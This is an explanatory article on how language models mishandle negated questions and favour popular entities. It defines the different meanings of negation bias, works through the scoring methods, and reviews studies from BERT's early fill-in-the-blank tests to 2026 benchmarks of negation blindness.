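# Negation bias and popularity bias in language models: how they arise and how they are measured

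## What the two biases are and how a controlled test works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Researchers have documented two tendencies in how LLMs answer questions. Models often respond to a negated question as if the word "not" were absent. This tendency has several names, including "negation bias", a term that also has other meanings. Models also often favour well-known people, places and things over obscure ones, which is usually called popularity bias.

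A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, reports that even recent commercial models often repeat their original answer when a question is negated. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of popularity bias. On a multiple-choice question whose right answer was Marie de' Medici, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois. Both women married Henry IV of France, but Marguerite's Wikipedia page has far more readers.

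One wrong answer of either kind is weak evidence of bias, because the model may lack the fact or the question may be unclear. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how a model produces an answer and exactly which error they are looking for.

### How a language model scores an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If A, B, C and D were the only possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

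Many multiple-choice tests use this calculation directly. Abdallah and colleagues give the model a question with four lettered options, read the logits of the four letters at the point where the answer should begin, and count the most likely letter as the model's choice. The experimenter can also see from the probabilities how close the other options came.

An answer of several tokens has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Because such products soon become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probability of an answer a after a text x is

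s(a | x) = Σ log P(aₖ | x, a₁ … aₖ₋₁).

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. A value closer to zero means a likelier answer. Longer answers add up more negative terms, so some studies divide the total by the number of tokens. Log-probabilities can show a change even when the visible answer stays the same. For example, adding "not" to a prompt may bring the log-probability of "Paris" much closer to that of "Madrid" without making "Paris" the likelier answer.

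A prompt is the text that a model receives. The simplest prompt for testing a fact has a blank to fill, as in "The capital of Spain is ___." BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence because it uses the words on both sides. Models of the GPT type continue a text from left to right, so the blank has to come at the end.

### Forms of negation

Linguists distinguish the negation cue (the word or affix that negates), the negated event, and the scope (the part of the sentence whose meaning changes). In "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", the cue is "not", the event is "go", and the scope ends before "but".

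Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, divide negation into two families. In the first, an operator such as "not" or "un-" attaches to a word or clause and reverses it. In the second, which they call lexical, the negative meaning lies in the words themselves. Their examples are searches for films and descriptions of films:

| Family | Type | Typical markers | Example |
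|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sentential | no, not, none | "Movies that do not feature Tom Hanks" |
| Operator | Exclusion, by exception | besides, except, but | "Movies with Tom Hanks besides Forrest Gump" |
| Operator | Exclusion, by quantity | all, some, no | "all movies with Tom Hanks" against "no movies with Tom Hanks" |
| Operator | Affixal | un-, in-, dis-, -less | "movies with unhappy endings" |
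| Lexical | Implicit | refuse, lack, fail, avoid | a film that "failed people's expectations" |
| Lexical | Contrasting | pairs of opposites | "very fast" against "very slow" |

These types do not all have the same logic. "Not" reverses a statement, while "besides" only removes some items from a set. In *Thunder-NUBench*, a test of sentence-level negation, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that "unhappy" is not a strict reversal of "happy". A person can be neither, so "She is happy" and "She is unhappy" can both be false, whereas "She is not happy" is true whenever "She is happy" is false. They also separate negation from contradiction. "Born in France" and "born in Italy" contradict each other, but neither is the negation of the other. A "not" may also apply to only part of a sentence, as in "He speaks English, but not fluently". A model that only detects the word "not" could mistake this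 for a full reversal.

The forms of negation a test contains therefore matter a good deal. Petcu and colleagues sorted the items of two existing tests for search systems by form. Of 225 pairs in NevIR, 79 used sentential negation, 54 affixal and 44 implicit, and 31 had no negation that fitted the taxonomy. In ExcluIR, more than 81% of the items were exclusions, so a good score mostly shows that a model handles "except" and similar words. On the team's own computer-generated items, people matched both searches of a pair to the right texts only about 66% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, so some of the errors models make on such items may come from the items themselves.

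### What "negation bias" refers to

The simplest error is negation failure, in which a model gives the same answer to a negated question as to the original, even though the negation makes that answer wrong. "Madrid" is an example. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) calls this "negation blindness".

Yoon and colleagues reserve "negation bias" for a narrower meaning, a fallback answer of the right kind that a model tends to give under negation, whatever the question. For example, a model might answer "Paris" whenever a question asks for a city that is not some country's capital. This is correct for Spain but wrong for France, so a fallback answer can hide a weakness on most questions and expose it on a few.

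In social psychology, "negation bias" refers to people's use of stereotype-marking negation, the habit of describing what breaks a stereotype with a negation ("not stupid" instead of "smart"). *The Negation Bias* (Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus, 2010) uses the term this way, and *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models* (Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem, 2025) looks for the same habit in models. The negation in these cases is correct, and the bias is the tendency to choose it over an affirmative description.

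A fourth use comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the large datasets, paid workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that these hypotheses contained clues to their labels. A simple text classifier that never saw the premise chose the right one of the three labels for about 67% of the examples in one dataset, SNLI, and 53% in another, MultiNLI. Negation was one clue, since a quick way to contradict a sentence about a boy in a pool is to write "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled "contradiction".

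Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, also call this learned shortcut "negation bias." Negation is a fairly reliable but rare clue to contradiction. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), 58.4% of the SNLI hypotheses with a negation were contradictions, against 33.3% by chance, but only 3.3% of contradictions had a negation. A model that relies on this clue gives the word "not" too much weight, whereas one that answers "Madrid" gives it too little.

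Negative bias is a separate tendency to answer "no" too often to yes-or-no questions, even when the questions contain no negation. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers "No" to "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" only because it is biased towards that word. To isolate this bias, they ask the same question in two formats, one that calls for "yes" or "no" and one that offers two written-out options. For each format they compute Δ, the accuracy on questions whose right answer is negative minus the accuracy on questions whose right answer is positive. Their score is half the difference between the two Δs. If a model reaches 90% on questions with negative answers and 60% on those with positive answers in the yes-or-no format, and 80% and 70% with written-out options, the Δs are 0.30 and 0.10 and the score is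 0.10. All four models they compared this way were more biased towards negative answers in the yes-or-no format, and the bias was strongest where a model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Negative bias can still distort a test of negation. If the task is to answer yes or no to whether the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true, a model that leans towards "no" will be right even if the word "not" had no effect on it. Questions whose answer is a name avoid this problem.

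### Two effects of popularity

Research on popularity concerns named entities, meaning people, places, organisations, works and products. An entity's popularity is how well known it is. "Popularity bias" can refer to two effects, and a study may find one without the other.

The recall gap is the difference in accuracy between questions about popular entities and questions about obscure ones. Popularity preference is choosing a popular entity over a less popular one when popularity is no reason to choose it. The Marguerite of Valois example appears to be a case of popularity preference.

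Evidence that a model prefers popular names has to come from which options it chooses, because a recall gap between popular and obscure entities can arise without any such preference. For example, a model might know 80% of the facts about popular entities and 20% of those about obscure ones, and guess evenly among four options when it doesn't know the fact. It would score 85% on the popular questions and 40% on the obscure ones, a gap of 45 points, with no preference for famous names. A preference could also affect questions the model can answer, since a famous wrong option might draw it away from an answer that it gives correctly when it sees no options.

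### Measuring popularity

Popularity can't be measured directly, so researchers use proxies, most commonly the page views of an entity's Wikipedia article. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* (2022) takes its proxies from Wikidata, a public database of facts: the number of properties in an entity's entry, the number of Wikimedia pages that link to it, and the entry's serial number, on the theory that editors add famous subjects early. Other studies count the Wikidata statements in which an entity appears.

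All of these measure the attention of readers and editors. A more direct measure is pretraining exposure, which is how often a model's training text mentions an entity. Few developers release that text. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could count mentions because the makers of the OLMo models publish theirs, some 7.4 trillion tokens. Counting was still difficult. They had to filter entities' alternative names because some, such as "US", are also ordinary words when written in lower case. Different entities can also share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, as Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, which describes a dataset of rivers, natural disasters and cars.

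To see whether two proxies agree, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It compares the order of the items and ignores the size of the numbers, which suits popularity because a few items attract a huge share of attention. In the RiDiC data, 81 rivers out of roughly 41,000 account for a third of all page views. Take five invented towns:

| Town | Page views | Rank | Mentions in text | Rank | Difference in rank |
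|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 50,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 8,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 900 | 4 | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 100 | 5 | 60 | 4 | 1 |

With n items, no ties and rank differences d, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no consistent relation. For towns D and E alone, the two measures give opposite orders and ρ is −1, so proxies can agree well over a wide range but badly within a narrow part of it.

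Real data show much the same pattern. Mozafari and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.755 between page views and pretraining exposure over all their entities, but only 0.10 among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The first figure is probably inflated, because the team kept only the most and least mentioned entities from a larger sample. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a ρ of just 0.351 between page views and mentions, though it counts mentions in only 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Page views also differ by language. For natural disasters, Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between English and Chinese page views. Abdallah and colleagues found a stronger relationship when they compared page views with the average log-probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, with a mean ρ of 0.70. Page views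 seem good enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training data.

### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled dataset consists of test items that differ in one feature only, so that an experimenter can put a change in the answer down to that feature. Two such items form a minimal pair. For negation, the pair can be as simple as this:

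- What is the capital of Spain?
- What is not the capital of Spain?

Yoon and colleagues build such pairs by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They look for repeated answers only where the model got the original question right, because a model that answers "Barcelona" to both questions is correct on the second by accident, whether or not it understood the negation. The control is still imperfect because people seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, so the second question is also a rarer kind of sentence than the first.

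For popularity, the question and the right answer stay fixed while the wrong options change:

- What is the capital of Australia? Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Brisbane?
- What is the capital of Australia? Canberra, Ballarat, Bendigo or Toowoomba?

Every wrong option is more famous than Canberra in the first version and less famous in the second. A model that guesses at random will score 25% on both, so ignorance alone cannot produce a difference in accuracy between them. The errors in the first version cannot show popularity bias on their own, because every wrong answer there is a more famous city, and random guessing would produce the same pattern.

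A popularity pair is harder to control than a negation pair because changing a name can change more than its popularity. For example, Sydney is Australia's largest city, which is some reason to think it is the capital. Abdallah and colleagues note that a world-famous name may also be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one if it has no connection to the question. They therefore checked whether the popularity of their wrong options was related to their plausibility, and found only a weak relation. They also asked some of the models each question without options first, to find the cases where a model could already give the right answer.

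## Early tests of negation, from BERT to GPT-3

In November 2019, about a year after Google released BERT, Kassner and Schütze published one of the first large tests of negation in language models, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In 2022 and 2023, several teams found that larger models did even worse on negation than smaller ones. Later experiments showed that this trend can reverse, and that some of the early tests had measured something other than an understanding of "not".

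### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Kassner and Schütze started from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that tests which facts a model has learned from its training text. Most of the sentences come from templates such as "X was born in Y", where a subject from a database replaces X and a blank replaces Y. They inserted "not" or a similar word into each template by hand, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences, such as "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___." Allyson Ettinger's earlier diagnostic tests used sets of 72 and 16 sentences.

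Kassner and Schütze gave the plain and negated versions of each sentence to five models and counted how often the top answer stayed the same. In the largest group, 20,006 sentences based on Wikidata, BERT-large repeated its top answer 45.0% of the time. One version of ELMo, a slightly older model, did so 89.4% of the time. On 2,996 sentences about common sense, the figures were 31.3% and 53.5%. They also compared how a model ranked all the possible words. The rank correlation between the plain and negated versions was above 0.85 in most groups, so "not" usually had little effect on the ranking.

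In some cases the negation even made the wrong answer more likely. BERT-large gave "fly" a log-probability of −0.5 after "Birds can" and −0.3 after "Birds cannot", a rise in probability from about 0.61 to 0.74. In other cases the answer changed correctly, as from "Toyota" after "Lexus is owned by" to "Ferrari" after "Lexus is not owned by".

The overlap figures are only a rough measure of negation failure. They include sentences where the model's first answer was wrong, in which case repeating it after "not" was correct. A low overlap can also be misleading. BERT-large repeated its answer for dates of birth only 0.3% of the time, but Kassner and Schütze attribute this to the rarity of sentences like "X was not born in 1850", which often led to nonsensical answers. The models also had no way to decline to answer.

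Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly predicted words that often occur with the subject of the sentence and ignored the negation. In a second experiment, whose results fit this explanation, they put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, the model predicted "talk". When the misleading word was one that BERT-large had already ranked highly, the model lost more than 60% of its correct answers in most groups of sentences.

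### Passing for the wrong reason

A model can also pass a negation test without handling negation. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained five copies of BERT, each on a different set of questions about passages of text. They then negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader?" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader?", and measured how closely the models' answers still matched the original ones. They used F1, which scores the word overlap between two answers from 0 to 100, so a low score on the negated questions is a good result.

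| Training data | F1, plain questions | F1, negated questions | Negated score as a share of plain score | Training questions with "n't" that have no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 3% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 | 72% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 | 94% | 37% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 | 48% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 | 87% | 14% |

Sen and Saffari say that four of the models repeated the original answer 48% to 94% of the time. These figures match the shares in the fourth column, so they are not strictly counts of questions. The model trained on SQuAD repeated the original answer less than 3% of the time and seemed to have mastered negation.

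The last column suggests another explanation. SQuAD 2.0 includes about 50,000 questions that look reasonable but have no answer in the passage, and the people who wrote them apparently used negation often. In the training set, 85% of questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" have no answer. The model could therefore do well by treating either word as a sign that it should not answer. Sen and Saffari did not test negated questions that have an answer, such as "Which of the brothers didn't go to sea?", which a model relying on this cue would wrongly decline to answer.

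In natural language inference, negation words are linked to the label "contradiction", so a model can pass in the same way. Mendelson and Belinkov note that negation words also predict the labels in FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence.

Removing such a shortcut is difficult. Mendelson and Belinkov examined models trained with other researchers' methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. They used a simple classifier to detect information about the shortcuts in the models' internal representations, including whether a hypothesis contained a negative word. The more strongly the training discouraged shortcuts, the more easily the classifier could detect them, even though the models did better on test items where the shortcuts fail.

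### Larger models do worse

By 2022 the largest models were far bigger than BERT. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion. Larger models had done better on most tasks, so it was a surprise when negation seemed to be an exception.

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) took 300 items from each of nine existing tests of common sense, sentence completion and factual knowledge. For each item they wrote an original prompt, which asked for the correct answer, and a negated prompt, which asked for an incorrect one. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters and the OPT models, a similar family from Meta. Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% on every test.

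A model that ignores the difference between the prompts would average 50%. If it picks the original prompt's correct option with probability p on both versions, it scores p on the original and 1 − p on the negated version, which always average to one half. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score on negated prompts falls from 40% to 10%. The larger models could therefore score worse on negated prompts because they were better at answering the original prompts, with no change in how they handled negation.

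Jang and colleagues tried several remedies. Extra training to follow instructions helped slightly, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. Showing a model a few solved examples helped only in some cases. Training it further on negated prompts raised its score on those prompts but lowered it on the original ones, so the average stayed near 50%. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the same items beat the best method by 31.3 percentage points.

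Most of these prompts use words such as "incorrect", "inappropriate" and "unnatural" instead of "not", and they ask for a deliberately bad answer, which people seldom want. The experiment is good evidence that the models ignored part of an unusual instruction, but weaker evidence about how they handle ordinary negated sentences.

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) covered more forms of negation. One of its tests uses negated facts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller". The error score is the total probability of the model's top answers that are on the list, divided by the total probability of all its top answers. For example, if the top two answers are "drug" at 0.3 and "plant" at 0.1, and only "drug" is on the list, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

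Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had the lowest error score. The score was 0.083 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 0.172 for GPT-3, and 0.195 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Part of this trend may again reflect differences in knowledge, because a small model that has not learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to answer "painkiller", with or without "not".

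A variation on the test gives better evidence that the models ignored negation. When Truong and colleagues put the affirmative sentence before the negated one, the error score rose sharply, because the models tended to repeat what they had just read. The score rose further when the researchers hid the subject of both sentences, so the repetition did not depend on knowing anything about the subject.

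The other tests ask whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, or whether one sentence follows from another. For InstructGPT, Truong and colleagues also tried a hint, which explained what antonyms and synonyms are or warned that the question involved negation. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
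| Synonym or antonym | 50 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| SNLI with "not" added | 33 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MultiNLI with "not" added | 33 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE with "not" added | 50 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Negation of part of a sentence | 33 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Negation and categories | 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

GPT-3 has almost 30 times as many parameters as GPT-J but still scored close to chance on most of these tests. InstructGPT did much better on five of the six, so its extra training seems to have mattered more than size. Truong and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knew what this training contained, and it may have included similar questions.

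The last test was the exception. A man who does not own a dog may still own another mammal, so "The man does not own a mammal" does not follow from "The man does not own a dog". Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT carried over a rule that holds only for affirmative sentences, where owning a dog does imply owning a mammal. They also warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well on a small sample of difficult items.

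### A trend that changes direction

In 2022 a competition called the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the tasks it selected was NeQA, a set of negated questions with two options, such as "Child does not want? A. love B. marriage", where the expected answer is "marriage". Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested 17 models from four families on 100 of these questions and found that accuracy could fall with size, rise with size, or fall and then rise. The direction depended on the models and on the prompt. The table gives the accuracy in percent of five models from one family, OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series:

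| Prompt | babbage | curie | davinci | davinci-v2 | davinci-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53 | 48 | 31 | 56 | 71 |
| Question with a hint | 51 | 48 | 49 | 88 | 86 |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 45 | 47 | 89 | 98 | 98 |

To explain the change of direction, Zhang and colleagues divide the task into answering the original question and noticing the negation. Let t₁ be the accuracy on the original questions and s the probability that the model treats a negated question differently from the original. The expected accuracy on the negated questions is then

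t = t₁s + (1 − t₁)(1 − s).

The first term covers cases where the model has the right answer and reverses its choice. The second covers cases where it has the wrong answer and fails to reverse it, so it is right by accident. Rewriting the formula as t = (1 − s) + t₁(2s − 1) shows that extra knowledge lowers the score when s is below one half and raises it when s is above. With s = 0, improving t₁ from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the score from 40% to 10%, as in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. With s = 0.9, the same improvement raises it from 58% to 82%.

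In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, t₁ rose fairly steadily, while accuracy at telling a negated question from the original stayed near chance and then jumped, going from 51% for davinci to 95% for davinci-v2 in the Text Series. The formula predicts the direction of the change better than the scores. From these measurements, it would give davinci about 14% and davinci-v2 about 85%, but their actual scores were 31% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues intended it only to explain the trends.

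Size alone cannot explain the upturn in the table. All three davinci models are in OpenAI's largest class, with 175 billion parameters or more, but OpenAI trained davinci-v2 and davinci-v3 differently from the first. The results therefore agree with the finding by Truong and colleagues that further training helps. Some of the other trends are weak, since a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. For example, the accuracy of the Jurassic models supposedly rose with size when they saw solved examples with reasoning, but their scores were 49%, 53% and 51%.

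*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) listed negation as an apparent systematic weakness. It also argued that failing a test is less reliable evidence about a model than passing one, and that there was little basis for predicting whether the weakness would last.

Two years later, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size again in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*. Only 4.3% of the SNLI items and 1.9% of the FEVER items they started from had a negated hypothesis, so they built pairs of hypotheses that differ only in a negation. For example, given a premise about a film's premiere in New York, the model has to judge both "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA". Exactly one sentence of each pair follows from its premise. The negated sentence is the one that follows in 1,087 of the 2,600 FEVER pairs, so a model can't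 do well by always rejecting negated sentences.

Nine open models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters were tested in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. All were less accurate on the negated sentences, but the loss was usually smaller in larger models. On the FEVER pairs, accuracy fell by 28.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 1.7% for Llama 3 with 70 billion. The rank correlation between size and robustness to negation, averaged over the languages, was 0.867.

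The trend was weaker on the SNLI pairs, whose short premises come from image captions. Llama 3 lost 8.8% with 3 billion parameters and 8.0% with 70 billion, while a Mistral model with 22 billion lost 18.8%, more than the version with 12 billion. Models did worst in Czech, but on the FEVER pairs the difference was statistically significant only against English. Machine translation may have added some errors, since one Ukrainian item turned a peanut butter and jelly sandwich into ice cream with soy beans.

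These results contradict the broad claim that size does not help with negation, although the models and tasks also differ from those of 2023. More recent findings are mixed. *NegNLI-BR*, a Portuguese inference test, found that many recent models handle negation well, including some small ones, and *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual models translate it reliably. Yet Yoon and colleagues found that recent models still give the original question's answer to 37–71% of negated questions. This difference may be because judging or translating a sentence with "not" is easier than producing a new answer that respects the negation.

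### What the training text leaves out

Most of these researchers suspected that the problem comes from the training text, where negation is less common than affirmation. Jang and colleagues speculated, without testing the idea, that a large model might treat a rare negation word almost as a grammatical error and continue as if the sentence were affirmative.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small-scale test of how the frequency of negation in training text affects models. They trained GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". When 0.01% of the added sentences were negated, larger models were worse at completing the negated form. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with model size, and at 1%, larger models did better. Training for longer on the same text had a similar effect to raising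 the share of negated sentences, presumably because the models saw each negated sentence more often.

An experiment by Kassner and Schütze suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences about 200 invented subjects. The text could say, for example, both that a subject "is good" and that it "is not bad". For some subjects they left out one of the two forms, to test whether the model could infer it from the other. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only about 20% of the new ones, with the same figures for affirmative and negated sentences. Equal exposure therefore taught the model particular statements but not how "good" and "not bad" are related. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, the model told true from false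 with 100% accuracy.

Negation is also fairly common in ordinary writing. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general texts contain a negation. But people seldom write down negative facts that everyone knows, such as that lions do not live in the ocean. Linguists and computer scientists call this kind of gap reporting bias. Because of it, a model may see "not" millions of times but see few statements about where lions do not live.

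To study the effect of this gap, Chen and colleagues collected 4,000 simple statements, half of them true and half false, and tested models on each one in two ways. In one test, the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, it received the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and had to write a true sentence, which here requires a negation. Before each test, the model saw a few solved examples.

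Given two examples, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 correctly answered "no" to 86.1% of the questions about false statements, but wrote a suitable negated sentence for only 48.7% of them. For Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, the figures were 81.0% and 15.9%. The InstructGPT model also answered 81.7% of the questions about true statements correctly, so a habit of answering "no" cannot explain its result. ChatGPT, given ten examples, had a much smaller gap, scoring 85.7% on the questions and 78.4% on the sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback helped, because people often use negation to correct a model.

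The keywords were not the main obstacle, since accuracy fell by only about 4 points when Chen and colleagues used them in the yes-or-no test too. When they asked the model to write a sentence in reply to a question, it did almost as well as on the yes-or-no test. Without solved examples, about 85% of these sentences began with "yes" or "no", so the model was in effect answering the question first. Chen and colleagues argue that training text contains many exchanges in which a negated statement follows a question, but few negated statements of obvious facts on their own.

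Chen and colleagues sorted the statements by how often their keywords occurred in the same sentence in two collections of text. For the most frequent combinations, the three best models did better on true statements and worse on false ones. For example, "worm" and "bird" often occur together, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. BERT similarly completed "Birds cannot" with a word that usually goes with birds.

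Adding more negative examples to the prompt, while keeping the same number of positive ones, improved the negated sentences without making the affirmative ones worse. Asking the models to reason first was less effective. With two examples, a short deduction helped Codex, a related OpenAI model, raise its share of correct negated sentences from 38.0% to 56.6%, but its share of correct affirmative ones fell from 96.6% to 86.9%. For text-davinci-002, the gain and the loss cancelled out, leaving its overall accuracy at 72.1%. In that case, the reasoning made the model use negation more often but did not make it better at deciding when a sentence needed it.

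## Tests that ask a question and then its negation

A model can get a negated question wrong even when the negation affects its answer. Suppose it answers "Toronto" to "What is the capital of Canada?" and "Ottawa" to "What is not the capital of Canada?" The "not" changed its answer, but the second answer is wrong because the model has the wrong city as the capital.

Two recent studies deal with this problem by asking every question in both forms and scoring the two answers together. Kim and colleagues use a negation blindness score, which is the share of all questions for which the model gives the correct original answer to both versions:

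score = |V₊ ∩ V₋| / |Q|

Here Q is the set of all questions, V₊ is the set for which the model answers the original version correctly, and V₋ is the set for which it gives that same correct answer to the negated version. The numerator counts the questions that belong to both V₊ and V₋. Take ten invented pairs of answers about capitals:

| Country | Answer to the original question | Answer to the negated question | Counts towards the score |
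|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Madrid | Madrid | yes |
| Italy | Rome | Rome | yes |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo | yes |
| France | Paris | Lyon | no |
| Germany | Berlin | Paris | no |
| Greece | Athens | Paris | no |
| Canada | Toronto | Ottawa | no |
| Australia | Sydney | Sydney | no |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | São Paulo | no |

The score is 4/10, or 40%. The model gets five negated questions wrong, but the one about Canada does not count because the model also got the original question about Canada's capital wrong.

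Since the denominator includes every question, the score also falls when a model knows less. A model that always ignored "not" but knew only three of the ten capitals would score 30%, which looks better than the 40% for the model in the table. Dividing by the number of questions the model first got right avoids this problem. The model in the table knew seven capitals and repeated four of them, a rate of 57%. Yoon and colleagues calculate their failure rates this way.

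### Four ways of asking

Kim and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with web pages that contain the answers. The model reads a passage before it answers, so the test depends more on reading than on memory. One passage says that Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at a festival in 1967. Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not.

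The researchers put each question in four formats:

| Format | Original | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is Beijing the capital of China? | Is {not Beijing} the capital of China? |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital of China? (four options) | What is not the capital of China? (same options) |
| Fill in the blank | ___ is the capital of China. | ___ is not the capital of China. |
| Free answer | What is the capital of China? | What is not the capital of China? |

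The braces in the first format avoid an ambiguity in English. People may answer "yes" to "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" to mean that it is. The instructions therefore defined "{not X}" as someone or something other than X, so the right answer is "no".

The next table gives the blindness scores of four models in percent. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published results, are the percentages of each model's correct answers to the original questions that it repeated when the questions were negated.

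| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 30.9 (41) | 36.0 (38) | 49.2 (57) | 43.0 (48) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 38.5 (46) | 67.7 (71) | 49.2 (57) | 34.3 (39) |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 (35) | 67.1 (70) | 42.7 (51) | 27.8 (32) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 (55) | 34.0 (35) | 53.4 (60) | 26.1 (31) |

No model was best or worst in every format. LLaMA repeated 39% of its correct answers on the negated question when answering freely, but 71% when given multiple-choice options. The multiple-choice results are especially poor because any of the other three options correctly answers the negated question. A model choosing at random would pick the original answer 25% of the time, whereas LLaMA picked it for 69% of the negated questions.

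Kim and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can mislead, because ChatGPT had the lowest blindness score on yes-or-no questions even though its average accuracy was 12 points below Mistral's. This comparison is a weak example, though. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 356 questions, so the two blindness scores differ by about three questions. ChatGPT also got fewer of the original questions right, and it repeated a larger share of those correct answers than Mistral did.

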